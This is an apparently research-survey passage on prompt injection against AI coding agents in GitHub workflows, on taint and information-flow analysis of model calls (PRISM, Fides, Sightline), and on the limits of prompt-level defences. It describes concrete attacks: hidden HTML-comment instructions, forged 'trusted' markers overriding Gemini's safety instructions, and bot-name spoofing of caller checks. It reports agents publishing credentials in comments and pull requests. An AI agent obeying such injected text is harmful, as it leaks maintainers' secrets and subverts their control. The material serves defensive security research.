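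Maintainers have accepted whatever the instruction files contain on the main branch, but a contributor may have rewritten those files on their own branch. If a job fetches that branch and starts an agent there, the agent may load the contributor's text as project policy.

### Who writes, who triggers, and what the agent makes of it

An outsider may be able to write text that the agent reads, trigger the run, or do both. GitHub's rules and the workflow file usually determine who can do each. How much authority the agent gives the text is a separate question, which depends on how the action assembles the prompt and on the model itself.

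Suppose a stranger opens an issue, and this triggers an agent that reads only merged code. The stranger controls none of the text the agent reads, and can do little except waste the project's money by triggering runs. If a maintainer instead asks an agent to look into the issue, the maintainer controls the trigger, but the agent reads text the stranger wrote.

Some tools separate the question of who can start an agent from the question of what text it reads. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, written for a program that checks workflow files for known mistakes, warns about agents that anyone can start. It also advises maintainers to keep untrusted input out of the prompt even when the trigger is restricted. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* describes a check on the author that maintainers can add in GitHub Agentic Workflows to stop a run before the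 agent starts. A different setting filters what the agent can read once it is running.

The choice of event determines who can start a job and what the job can access. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, sorts the triggers that outsiders can set off by whether the job has secrets. On its list, only an ordinary `pull_request` event from a fork starts a job without them. If a maintainer moved a review prompt, unchanged, from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, the same outsider's text would reach an agent in a job with secrets. Maintainers have a reason to make this change, because most agents need a secret key to call their model.

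A stranger can't trigger a scheduled workflow, but scheduling doesn't make the text it reads any safer. Google's vulnerable example for triaging issues in batches ran on a schedule, so a stranger only had to open an issue that the next run would read.

### Caller checks that relied on a name

Wiz also found a way to bypass the built-in caller checks in `anthropics/claude-code-action` and `openai/codex-action`. Both actions normally require the caller to have write access, but each had a setting to allow bots.

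A GitHub App is a program that acts on GitHub through its own bot account. Anyone can create one, and it can open issues in repositories that have never installed it. The two actions recognised bots by the ending of the account name, without checking whether they had any permissions on the repository. A workflow that admitted all bots therefore admitted anyone who created an app. A workflow that admitted one bot by name was safer, but if nobody had registered that name, an attacker could register it.

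Many projects make an exception for Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. Wiz showed that an outsider could make Dependabot appear as the account behind a run on the outsider's own pull request. The name was genuine this time, but Dependabot was acting at the outsider's request.

After Wiz's report, OpenAI added a finer setting for individual bots and stopped treating Dependabot as trusted. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a maintainer allows need not have write access. All of these bypasses required the maintainer to have loosened a setting, so they did not affect every user of the two actions. They do affect how to interpret TaintAWI's results, because TaintAWI accepts a restricted list of bots as a guard. Some of the 362 workflows it set aside as guarded may have been open to these bypasses, but neither study reports how many.

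### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan's *Comment and Control* (2026) tests the same pattern on agents from three companies. Guan, a security researcher, found the first case alone and confirmed the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the infrastructure attackers usually use to direct compromised machines. In these attacks, the attacker's text and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

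The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The attack entered through the pull request's title, which the action inserted into the prompt without sanitizing it. The agent had no restrictions on its tools and inherited the job's credentials, which it published in its review comment. Anthropic blocked one command and expanded its security documentation. Guan objects that the agent could get the same information in other ways, and recommends permitting only the tools that a task needs. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes the new documentation, which says to use the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends a repository setting that makes outside contributors' workflows wait for a maintainer's approval.

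The Gemini CLI action added outside text to the agent's context from an issue's title and comments. The agent published its own API key in a public comment, and Google accepted the report and paid a bounty.

GitHub's Copilot agent starts work on a code change when somebody assigns it an issue. Guan hid instructions for the agent in an HTML comment in an otherwise harmless issue. The maintainer who assigned the issue could not see the instructions on the rendered page, but the agent read them and put credentials into a pull request. Guan got past the environment filtering, secret scanning and network firewall that GitHub had added. The firewall was of limited use because the agent has to be able to send its work to GitHub. GitHub described the underlying exposure as an architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

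Guan contrasts the first two cases with the usual indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text somewhere and waits for a victim to point an assistant at it. In a triggered workflow, posting the text also starts the run. The Copilot attack still needs a victim to point the agent at the text, but it weakens the argument for approval as a safeguard, because the agent read different text from what the maintainer approved.

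Guan also notes that the attack on the Claude action works only where a project has given outsiders' pull requests access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`. The same general pattern appeared again in August 2026, when Underhill (2026, *Black Hat 2026*) reported research by the security company Novee in which a single untrusted issue could compromise workflows using agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

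### Passing only the issue number

Wang and colleagues advise passing the agent only an issue's number, which it looks up with a constrained command. A stranger still writes the issue, and the trigger is the same, but the text now reaches the model as a tool result instead of appearing among the maintainer's own sentences. Developers can train models to give tool results less authority than the prompt, so there is some reason to expect an improvement, but the evidence for one is poor. In Daelman's tests on Anthropic's action, with the caller check off, fetching the text made little difference.

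The word "constrained" probably matters more than the number. In an example on sysdesign-wiki, Claude reads a pull request's title from one file and writes a category to another, with permission to do nothing else. The model sees the full title, but if the restrictions hold, a hostile title can at most cause Claude to write the wrong text in the category file at that step. Later steps should check that text before using it. The restrictions would protect the project just as well if the title were in the prompt instead of a file.

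Fetching also creates a timing problem, because an event record holds the issue's text as it was when the event happened, while a fetch returns the current text. A maintainer might read an issue and approve it for the agent, and its author might then edit it before the agent fetches it. Cybersensus, reporting on research by RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security, describes this weakness in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, where Claude would treat the edited text as trusted with no sign that it had changed since the trigger. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) adds that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations before publication. A workflow that relies on approval should therefore check, outside the model, that nobody has edited the issue since it was approved.

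The change can hide the path from a static scanner. The issue number is not tainted, so TaintAWI will report nothing if the workflow has no other path. But the Trail of Bits checklist lists the design that Wang and colleagues recommend as a weakness. An auditor following the checklist would search prompts for commands that fetch issues or pull requests, and would therefore flag this design.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Trail of Bits rates a fetched source as less severe than one pasted directly into the prompt, and Wang and colleagues claim only that their pattern is "safer". But the checklist's test works only if the prompt spells out the command, and many prompts don't. A maintainer can ask the agent to investigate an issue, and the agent then decides whether to open a linked discussion or search the web. Trail of Bits tells auditors to mark such steps as invisible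 to static analysis of the workflow file.

An analyst can still list the places that the agent has permission to read. If the agent can read issues, every issue is a source, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. If it can browse the open web, every page it can reach is a source too. The list will include many places the agent never reads, but it doesn't depend on guessing what the agent will read, and maintainers can shorten it by removing permissions.

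### Filtering by author

Fetching has one clear advantage over pasting, because another program can inspect the text on the way. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes such a check in GitHub Agentic Workflows. A gateway between the agent and GitHub examines each item that a tool call returns and removes any whose trust level is too low before the model sees it. This is a guard in the strict sense, because the wording of an item cannot affect whether the gateway lets it through.

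The highest level is for merged code. Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators ranks next, followed by content from other contributors and then from people with no history in the project. Content from accounts that a maintainer has blocked never passes. According to GitHub's reference page, the default for public repositories admits only merged content and content with roughly a collaborator's standing. Maintainers can raise an issue's level by adding an approval label.

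This works well for an agent that edits code, which rarely needs input from strangers. Triage is harder because its purpose is to read strangers' messages. For community triage, GitHub suggests a lower setting that admits past contributors and excludes anonymous and first-time accounts. But many people who report bugs have no other connection with the project, so this setting would exclude their reports too. A maintainer who wants the agent to see every report has to use the lowest setting, and GitHub advises against applying the agent's output without review in that case.

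The filter sets an item's level by the standing of the person who posted it, even if someone else wrote the words. If a collaborator quotes a stranger's message in a comment, the quotation gets the collaborator's level. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker with a maintainer's account would also pass the filter. An approval label applies to the whole issue, so here too it might cover edits made after the approval.

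### Why delimiters and warnings are not guards

Many of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues reviewed relied on the prompt for protection, for example by telling the agent to ignore injected instructions. This protection is weak because the model that is supposed to follow the warning also reads the attack. Delimiters, which mark where the outside text begins and ends, depend on the same model.

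Guan's Gemini case shows how a marker can fail. The action labelled the outside text as additional content, but the attacker's comment included its own section, falsely labelled as trusted. Lyons reports that this was enough to override Gemini's safety instructions. The model had to distinguish the real label from the fake one. A program could prevent this kind of imitation by generating an unpredictable marker for each run, which the attacker could not copy. The text between the markers could still influence the model.

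Models also sometimes resist revealing secrets, but Wiz found that this depends on what they recognise as secret. The models it tested were less likely to reveal secrets that a workflow handles in the usual way than credential files created by an earlier login step. In one test, Gemini refused to post such a file's contents in an issue but printed them in the workflow log. Wiz therefore recommends assuming that an injection will succeed wherever an attacker controls the input.

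The best case for prompt-level defences comes from Microsoft (2026), whose researchers had seen real injection attempts in public repositories. They advise maintainers to name every kind of text the agent may read, state that all of it is untrusted data, give the agent a single job, and tell it to refuse anything else. They expect this to make the agent more predictable and stop simple exploits, but they don't measure how many it stops. These instructions take almost no effort to add, and they should help most against attackers who post the same text in many repositories, as in the September campaign, because such attackers can't tailor their wording to each prompt.

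Telling an agent to treat outside text as data should also help more when its task is narrow. A labelling agent has no reason to do anything that an issue asks, so a request to open a file is out of place. An agent that resolves issues, however, has to do what they ask. Microsoft observed an attempted attack on such an agent in a copy of a documentation project. An issue was disguised as an ordinary feature request, and the agent opened a pull request that added hidden malicious code to a page. An instruction to treat the issue only as data would have been hard to follow, because the agent's job was to carry out feature requests.

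A program can remove hidden text before the model reads anything. Wiz found that Anthropic's main action strips HTML comments, invisible characters and text in several other hiding places. Visible instructions still get through, so this filtering alone cannot keep an attacker's instructions out of the prompt. It is most useful when a maintainer has to approve the run, because what the maintainer sees is then closer to what the agent will read.

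## Classifying what a model call does with its inputs

Once a stranger's text is in a prompt, an analyst must decide how far to trust what the model returns. TaintAWI treats the whole answer as attacker-influenced, but many prompts combine several inputs, and the model may use only some of them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, a method that classifies what a model did with each input and uses the class to decide whether taint should carry over to the answer. The "NL/PL boundary" is the point where data passes between natural language and programming language.

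### The missing data-flow summary

A program that calls a model usually has a prompt template with *placeholders*, slots that it fills with values at run time. The paper writes such a call as

```
o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])
```

Here *T* is the template, *p1* to *pn* are the values in its placeholders, *M* is the model, and *o* is the output that later code uses. The problem is to determine which placeholders influence *o*.

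When an analysis tool can't tell from a function's code which inputs can influence its output, it relies on a *data-flow summary* that lists them. Researchers have built summaries for web requests, for Android's system callbacks and for calls between programming languages. A model call has no code that describes the transformation, and the same model may copy an input in one prompt, reduce it to a yes or no in another and ignore it in a third. A summary that covered every possible prompt would have to treat every input as a possible influence on the output. PRISM therefore summarises the model call separately at each place it occurs in a program.

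Without a summary, a tool has two simple options. It can treat the model's output as influenced by every input in the prompt (*conservative merge*) or by none of them, so that the analysis stops at the call (*truncation*). According to Xu and colleagues, established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep truncate, because they never mark a model's return value as tainted.

Truncation misses every Prompt-to-Script path. Conservative merge catches them all, but it causes *label creep*, the spread of taint to data that the tainted input did not influence. Label creep gets worse when a program chains calls, feeding each answer into the next prompt. One tainted answer then taints nearly everything downstream, and the taint marks no longer help the analyst decide what to check first.

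### Five levels, three forms and 25 labels

PRISM classifies each placeholder along two dimensions. The first has five levels and describes how much of the placeholder's content survives in the output. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, which treats a program as a channel and measures how much information passes through it.

| Level | What survives | Example, if the input is an issue's text |
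|---|---|---|
| L4, lexical preservation | The wording | A reply that quotes the issue's error message |
| L3, semantic preservation | The meaning, in different words | A rephrased version of the request |
| L2, compressed | The main points | A two-sentence summary of a long report |
| L1, signal extraction | A single property | The label "bug", or a severity score |
| L0, blocked or absent | Nothing visible | A refusal, or an answer that makes no use of the issue |

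The second dimension is the form of the output: natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or an executable artifact such as code or a shell command. Xu and colleagues include form because it affects what the program can do with the content. They argue that no part of the program could execute an attacker's command if the model merely described it in prose. GitHub's old starter template for summarising issues is a counterexample because it pasted the model's prose into a shell script. The output's form is a useful clue to the danger, but the program's next step determines whether anything executes.

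Two of the paper's authors derived 15 labels from these dimensions. They then reviewed 200 randomly chosen pairs, each a placeholder and the output of its call, and added ten labels for patterns the first set missed. A second review added none. The 25 labels form eight groups. Some groups match a single level, such as verbatim copying at L4 or compression at L2. Others span several levels, because a model can write new code while copying its input exactly or taking only a hint from it.

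### From labels to a yes or no

A taint analysis needs a yes or no for each placeholder, and PRISM gets there through five definitions. The first is a labelling function *L*, which gives each placeholder a set of labels. The second obtains these labels by consensus when there are several labellers. The third is the *non-reachable set* *N*, which contains the labels for content that leaves no visible trace in the output: Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal. The fourth is the *reachability predicate*:

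```
reach(p) = no    if every label in L(p) belongs to N
           yes   otherwise
```

The fifth collects these answers for all the placeholders at a call, and the collection is the data-flow summary.

Suppose a workflow asks a model to label a code change, using a description written by a maintainer and a branch name chosen by an outsider:

```
T: Choose one label for this change: bug, feature or docs.
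   Branch: [branch]
   Description: [description]

branch      = "patch-1"
description = "Corrects two spelling mistakes in the manual"
o           = "docs"
```

The description determined the answer, so its label is Category Label, which is in L1 and not in *N*. The branch name had no visible effect, so its label is Ignored.

```
L(description) = {Category Label}    reach(description) = yes
L(branch)      = {Ignored}           reach(branch)      = no
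```

Only the branch name is tainted, so PRISM treats "docs" as clean. Conservative merge would mark it as tainted. If the outsider had written the description instead, both methods would mark the answer as tainted, even though it is a single word from a fixed list.

Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound relative to its labelling, meaning that if the labels are correct, the predicate never drops a placeholder whose content appears in the output. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions, because *N* contains only labels that stand for no visible content. It does not hold if a labeller wrongly marks a placeholder as Ignored.

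Even correct labels don't quite solve the formal problem, which is to identify the placeholders that *influence* the output. The predicate records whether a placeholder's content *appears* in the output. The paper's example of L0 is a system prompt telling the model it is a helpful assistant. That content doesn't appear in the output, but a different system prompt might have produced a very different answer.

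The Policy Refusal label has the same problem. If a stranger's issue makes a model refuse, the stranger has determined the output, but PRISM counts the issue as not reaching the output. Usually the only result is a missing label or comment. The consequences are worse if a later step treats anything other than a warning as approval, because the stranger could then get past the check by provoking a refusal.

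### How consistently people and models apply the labels

The data came from PromptSet, a collection of Python programs on GitHub that call language models. An agent located the calls, inferred a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, and ran the completed prompts. This produced 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

Models from three independent families labelled the pairs with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.72 when human experts joined. These scores are good for a scheme with 25 labels and suggest that the definitions are clear. The labels could still be wrong, since all the labellers might overlook the same subtle influence.

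Xu and colleagues also use the agreement to support the broader claim that the prompt template determines the relationship between placeholder and output more than the particular model does. This evidence is weak because the labellers judged the same recorded outputs, so their agreement can't show that a different model would have used the placeholder the same way.

Every pair fit the taxonomy, and the paper estimates a 0.09% chance that the next file would need a new label. This supports the claim that the list covers ordinary programs. It is weaker evidence that the labels draw the distinctions a security analyst needs, because a broad enough label can cover almost anything.

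About 7% of the pairs were fully blocked, so conservative merge was right about the other 93%, and even perfect labels would let an analysis drop only about 7% of flows. The blocked share varies between datasets. It was 15% in an earlier version of the paper, which used 24 labels and 9,083 pairs. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later work with the same lead author, puts it at 12–14%. All three figures are low because programmers rarely put a value in a prompt unless they want the model to use it. This is especially true of the issue text in a triage workflow, which is the main reason for making the call.

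### The taint test

A second experiment tested whether the labels help to find vulnerabilities. Each of its 353 cases paired a placeholder with a dangerous operation in the same program. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers randomly sampled 500 files and drew the pairs from the 62 that contained an operation such as running code, issuing a shell command or querying a database. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could influence what reached the operation through the model's answer. By majority vote, they decided that the attacker could in 110 pairs and could not in 243.

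The paper scores each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real flows found). Flagging every pair scored 47.5%, the best competing method in the current version 62.8%, and PRISM 81.7%. The gain held across four model families.

The 47.5% baseline is weaker than conservative merge would be in practice, because the baseline flags a pair even when the program never passes the model's answer to the dangerous operation. An ordinary taint analyser would follow the answer through the code, as TaintAWI does, and discard many of those pairs. A fair test of the taxonomy would compare PRISM with a method that traces the code equally well but treats every placeholder as reaching the output.

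The current version has no ablation that separates these two steps, but the earlier version allows a rough estimate. Its pipeline first used the labels to discard pairs, then gave the code to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether an attacker could use the model's answer to hijack the operation.

| Method in the earlier version | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
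| Flag every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% | 243 | 0 |
| Labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% | 204 | 2 |
| Claude reads code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% | 28 | 22 |
| The same, with labels added to the prompt | 89.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% | 9 | 32 |
| Labels first, then Claude reads the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 2 | 14 |

The labels removed 39 false alarms, and the code-reading step removed 202 of the 204 that remained. Xu and colleagues did not run the second step on all 353 pairs, so its score without the labels is unknown. At worst, Claude would have wrongly flagged all 39 false alarms and missed the two real flows that the labels had discarded, for an F1 of about 78%. At best, it would have judged all 41 pairs correctly and scored about 93%, slightly better than the full pipeline. The taxonomy's effect on F1 is therefore between a gain of about 15 points and a loss of one.

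The labels could be expected to help somewhat, because the question to Claude in the second step did not mention a placeholder, so only the labels could distinguish two placeholders that fed the same call. Adding the labels to a single combined prompt worked less well. It reduced false alarms but made Claude miss ten more real flows, and the paper attributes these misses to the model doubting its own analysis of the code.

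The error counts in the current version also don't match its results table. It reports 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which would give an F1 of 84.5% with 110 real flows. The best row in the table has an F1 of 81.7% and implies about 7 misses and 39 false alarms. The reported counts may describe a different run. The difference matters when choosing a tool, because PRISM would have missed 15% of the real flows by the reported counts but only about 6% by the table.

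The reviewers' assumption that an attacker controlled every placeholder also makes the method look more useful than it is, because a real outsider controls only some. In the files where the earlier version's labels removed the most code from an analysis, the ignored placeholders held things such as fixed system prompts, configuration values and the agent's own records, which outsiders usually can't write. A taint analysis with an accurate list of sources would never have marked these placeholders, so a label that clears them would not improve it.

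### Which labels led to dangerous operations

For each common label, the earlier version gives the share of pairs in which influence reached the dangerous operation. A pair can count towards several labels.

| Label | Pairs that propagated | All pairs with the label | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code Snippet | 20 | 21 | 95.2% |
| JSON-Only Template | 5 | 7 | 71.4% |
| Non-JSON Template | 14 | 23 | 60.9% |
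| Computed Number | 7 | 13 | 53.8% |
| Category Label | 11 | 21 | 52.4% |
| Binary Decision | 4 | 11 | 36.4% |
| Content Expansion | 49 | 140 | 35.0% |
| Template Slotting | 20 | 58 | 34.5% |
| Keyword Echo | 55 | 172 | 32.0% |
| Paraphrase Rewrite | 14 | 88 | 15.9% |
| Ignored | 7 | 49 | 14.3% |
| General Summarization | 1 | 43 | 2.3% |

Code Snippet has the highest propagation rate, as expected when programs run the code that a model writes. Among the other classes, the rate has little to do with how much of the input survives in the output. Category labels, which keep only one property of the input, propagated more often than echoed keywords. Summaries preserve the main points but propagated less often than inputs that the model supposedly ignored. The rates partly reflect what programmers do with each kind of output. They often use a category to choose the next operation, but they seldom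 pass a summary to a database or shell.

The rates could help an analyst decide which paths to check first in similar Python programs. They would transfer poorly to GitHub workflows, where a one-line mistake can paste a summary into a shell script.

The Ignored row matters most because PRISM uses that label to discard paths. In the current version, 4 of the 30 pairs labelled Ignored (13%) still propagated, compared with 31% of all pairs in the test, so the label is informative. With only 30 pairs, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 30%. The earlier version attributes two of its misses to placeholders that influenced the output indirectly, such as a system prompt that shaped the style of the generated code.

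An analyst can tolerate that error rate when deciding what to look at first, but it is too high for a rule that removes paths from the map, because nobody would look at those paths again.

### Ordinary values and hostile ones

The values used for the 8,119 pairs were plausible guesses at what each program would normally receive. For a taint analysis, this is a more serious weakness than the occasional wrong label, because an attacker can choose values that the program would not normally receive.

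In the branch-name example, "patch-1" gave the model nothing to act on, so Ignored was the correct classification. But an outsider could choose a branch name that contains an instruction about which label to apply. If the model followed it, the branch name would determine the output, and the correct classification for that run would be Category Label. Ignored describes the first run correctly but may not describe later ones. Branch names are a realistic route for attacker-written text, since the hackerbot-claw campaign put shell commands in one.

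The reviewers in the taint test were asked what could happen if an attacker controlled the value, while the labels described what had happened with an ordinary value. This difference, rather than careless labelling, may explain some of PRISM's misses.

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues had other models infer 100 values afresh, then relabelled the new outputs. The yes-or-no answer stayed the same for 96–98% of the pairs, which offers some reassurance about ordinary use. But both sets of values were meant to be plausible, so the check does not cover values chosen to change the model's behaviour. They also prove that a model can be almost insensitive to an input at one value and still change its answer completely at another.

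The labels suit *backward slicing* better. A backward slice is the set of code lines that can affect a chosen point in a program, and developers use it to understand code or track down a bug. A developer who wants to know how a program behaves in normal use has good reason to test it with normal values. In files with ignored placeholders, PRISM made slices 23% smaller on average, and a manual check found no lost dependency.

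### Six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw

The paper's last security test did use hostile inputs. It drew on OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant with 512 reported vulnerabilities. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers tried to reproduce each of OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six still worked. The researchers credit safety training in the models for the failure of the others. The code before and after each of the six fixes provided six vulnerable cases and six patched ones, and PRISM classified all twelve correctly.

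The paper calls the six cases CVEs, but the earlier version gives CVE numbers for only two.

The first fits PRISM's account well. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw built its system prompt. OpenClaw copied the name of the assistant's working folder into the prompt without sanitizing it, so special characters in the name could break the prompt's structure and add an attacker's instructions. The fix removes those characters before the name reaches the model. This changes the model's input, so it could well change what the model does.

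The second, CVE-2026-22175, is the paper's main example, and it fits less well. The source was a message from an attacker, and the route ran through the model to a tool that executes commands. Xu and colleagues write that the attack's success depends on whether the message reaches the operation that starts a program. But OpenClaw had a guard on that route, which let users approve a command permanently. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, places the flaw in this guard. An approval could apply to a wrapper program that runs other programs, so a different command run through the same wrapper would also count as approved.

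The fix also changed the guard, not the attacker's message or the prompt. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25121 · Npm · Openclaw* explains that approvals now apply to the program inside the wrapper, and that OpenClaw denies approval when it can't safely tell which program that is. The earlier version nevertheless reports that after patching, the model ignored the hostile input in five cases and refused in the sixth, and attributes this to the fixes changing how the model processes such input. For CVE-2026-22175 that explanation is hard to accept, because a model could request the same command as before and the repaired guard would stop it. The model may have behaved differently on the second run, in which case PRISM's correct verdict rested on the wrong reason.

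Twelve cases are also too few to establish high accuracy. A method that was wrong one time in five would still get all twelve right about once in fifteen attempts if the cases were independent. These cases came in related pairs, so they are even weaker evidence.

PRISM also started with inputs already known to work, so its labels described successful attacks. An analyst searching for new vulnerabilities would not have such inputs, but could get similar labels by classifying every real run as it happens, using the value the outsider actually supplied. That would avoid the problem of ordinary values, but it would be slow and expensive. *Sightline* reports about 13 seconds and four cents for each placeholder and labeller, and a consensus needs several labellers. The labellers would also be models reading the attacker's text, so the attacker could try to persuade them that the main model had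 ignored it.

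## Measuring which inputs the output used

A program that runs an agent often has to decide within moments whether to allow an action. Knowing whether a stranger's text shaped that action would help, but PRISM's method of asking several models to label each input is too slow. Newer tools try to detect this influence in the model's own computation. They are mainly useful for *information-flow control*, a defence that attaches security labels to data and restricts where that data can go.

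### Labels that follow the data

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces information-flow control back to work from 1976 and lists two recent agent designs, CaMeL and Fides, among its descendants. Microsoft researchers built Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

In Fides, every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When data from several places comes together, Fides *joins* the labels by taking the most restrictive combination. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. For reader lists, the join keeps only the people on every list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Only Alex and Priya may read one message, and only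 Alex and Marco may read another. A reply written after reading both gets the label

```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking.

The join matters most at the model call, where Fides gives the model's response the joined labels of everything in the prompt. This applies conservative merge to secrecy as well as integrity. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels, so enforcement doesn't rely on the model to detect an attack. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

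Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without policies, a basic agent allowed 152 injections to succeed. With the policies on, none succeeded, by the researchers' own count after they reviewed the benchmark's results by hand. The guarantee covers direct flows of data, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about the secrets it has read.

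### A small case of label creep

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to summarise a new issue and then correct a spelling mistake in the project's README. The policy forbids writing to a file once the agent has read anything untrusted.

| Step | Integrity label afterwards | Does the step use the issue's content? |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer makes the request | Trusted | No |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted | Yes |
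| The agent writes the summary | Untrusted | Yes |
| The agent reads the README | Untrusted | No |
| The agent tries to save the corrected README | Untrusted, so the policy refuses | No |

The policy would have allowed the agent to correct the README before reading the issue. The refusal protects the project if the issue contains hidden instructions, but most issues don't, and in those cases the label has spread to a correction that the issue never influenced.

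Microsoft has added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses a similar triage agent as its example and acknowledges that an untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Coarse starting labels make this worse. GitHub's server for connecting agents to repositories can now supply labels, but it marks both issues and files from public repositories as untrusted. With those labels, the policy would block the README correction in either order.

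When Costa and colleagues switched the policies on and ran AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without any attack, the basic agent's completion rate fell from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on chat tasks. Some of that loss is intended, since many tasks in the benchmark require the agent to act on untrusted text.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures label creep more directly. In 140 control cases where nothing flowed from source to sink, Fides-style labels raised a false alarm in 94, while the paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, raised one. The same labels missed 92 of 200 real flows, including 25 of the 30 in which data passed between sessions or agents. Joining every label at the model call catches an influence only if the rest of the system preserves those labels.

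Fides reduces creep by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the text in a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to other tools. If the agent needs information about the text, a separate model without tools can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because whoever wrote the text controls only one bit. That is reasonable when the bit determines whether to look for a meeting request, but much less so when it determines whether to publish a release. With variables and policies together, the agent completed 59% of the office tasks and 48% of the chat tasks using GPT-4o, and did better using the stronger model o1.

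Another approach is to work out which inputs mattered and keep only their labels. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) gave outputs a less restrictive label than a baseline method did in more than 85% of cases. According to Costa and colleagues, Siddiqui's method finds the influential inputs and then regenerates the response from those alone. Most designs still give a model's output the combined labels of all its inputs, as the agent design *SPA* (August 2026) does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem.

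### What Sightline tries to measure

Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, estimates which placeholders a model's output used, based on the model's internal activity. It works on a *recorded call*, which is a completed prompt and the output the model produced from it.

As in PRISM, a placeholder *reaches* the output if the output visibly reflects its content, including through a decision, number or format that the content determined. A *miss* is a placeholder that reaches the output but that the tool prunes, removing its label. A *spurious flow* is a placeholder that the tool reports even though it doesn't reach the output.

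Sightline lets its user set a target miss rate, α, which applies to *call sites*, the places in a program that call a model. Suppose a call site is drawn at random from those the tool will analyse, and then one of its true flows is drawn at random. The tool is *calibrated per call site* if the probability of missing that flow is at most α. Xu and colleagues chose this unit because flows at one call site share a prompt template and tend to be missed together. A rate averaged over individual flows could depend on a few call sites with many flows.

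### Why information has to pass through attention

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. It updates these vectors through a series of layers. Most operations in a layer work on one position at a time. The exception is *attention*, which lets a position take in information from earlier ones. If the word "crash" in an issue affects the label that the model writes 200 tokens later, it must do so through attention.

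Each layer has several attention *heads*. From the vector *h* at each position, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For position *t*, it compares the query with the key of every position *i* up to *t*, and the results determine how much of each value it collects:

```
a(t,i) = softmax( q_t · k_i / √d )
m_t    = sum over i ≤ t of a(t,i) · v_i
o_t    = W_O · m_t
```

Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights *a* that add up to 1. The query and key vectors each have *d* entries. The head adds its output *o* to the vector at position *t*.

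Now suppose the vector at an earlier position *s* changes slightly. Xu and colleagues show that the effect on the head's output is

```
∂o_t/∂h_s = a(t,s) · W_O · [ W_V + (v_s − m_t) · q_tᵀ · W_K / √d ]
```

*W_K*, *W_V* and *W_O* are matrices the model learned in training. The first term in the brackets is the change in what position *s* contributes, and the second is the change in how much attention it receives. The weight *a(t,s)* multiplies both terms, so a head that gives *s* no weight cannot pass on a small change at *s*.

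Information can also travel in stages, when one position reads *s* and a later position reads that one. Xu and colleagues extend the result to such chains across all layers, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified their mathematical proof. If no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, a small change to the placeholder has no first-order effect on the output.

In practice this theorem almost never clears a placeholder, because softmax weights are nearly always above zero. It also covers only small changes. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a placeholder a weight of about two billionths, yet replacing the placeholder's content would flip the output, because the replacement also changes the key and so draws attention that the original did not. They found no true flow with so small a weight in their data, but the example shows that a very low weight is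 not enough to clear a placeholder.

### Reading, sensitivity and removal

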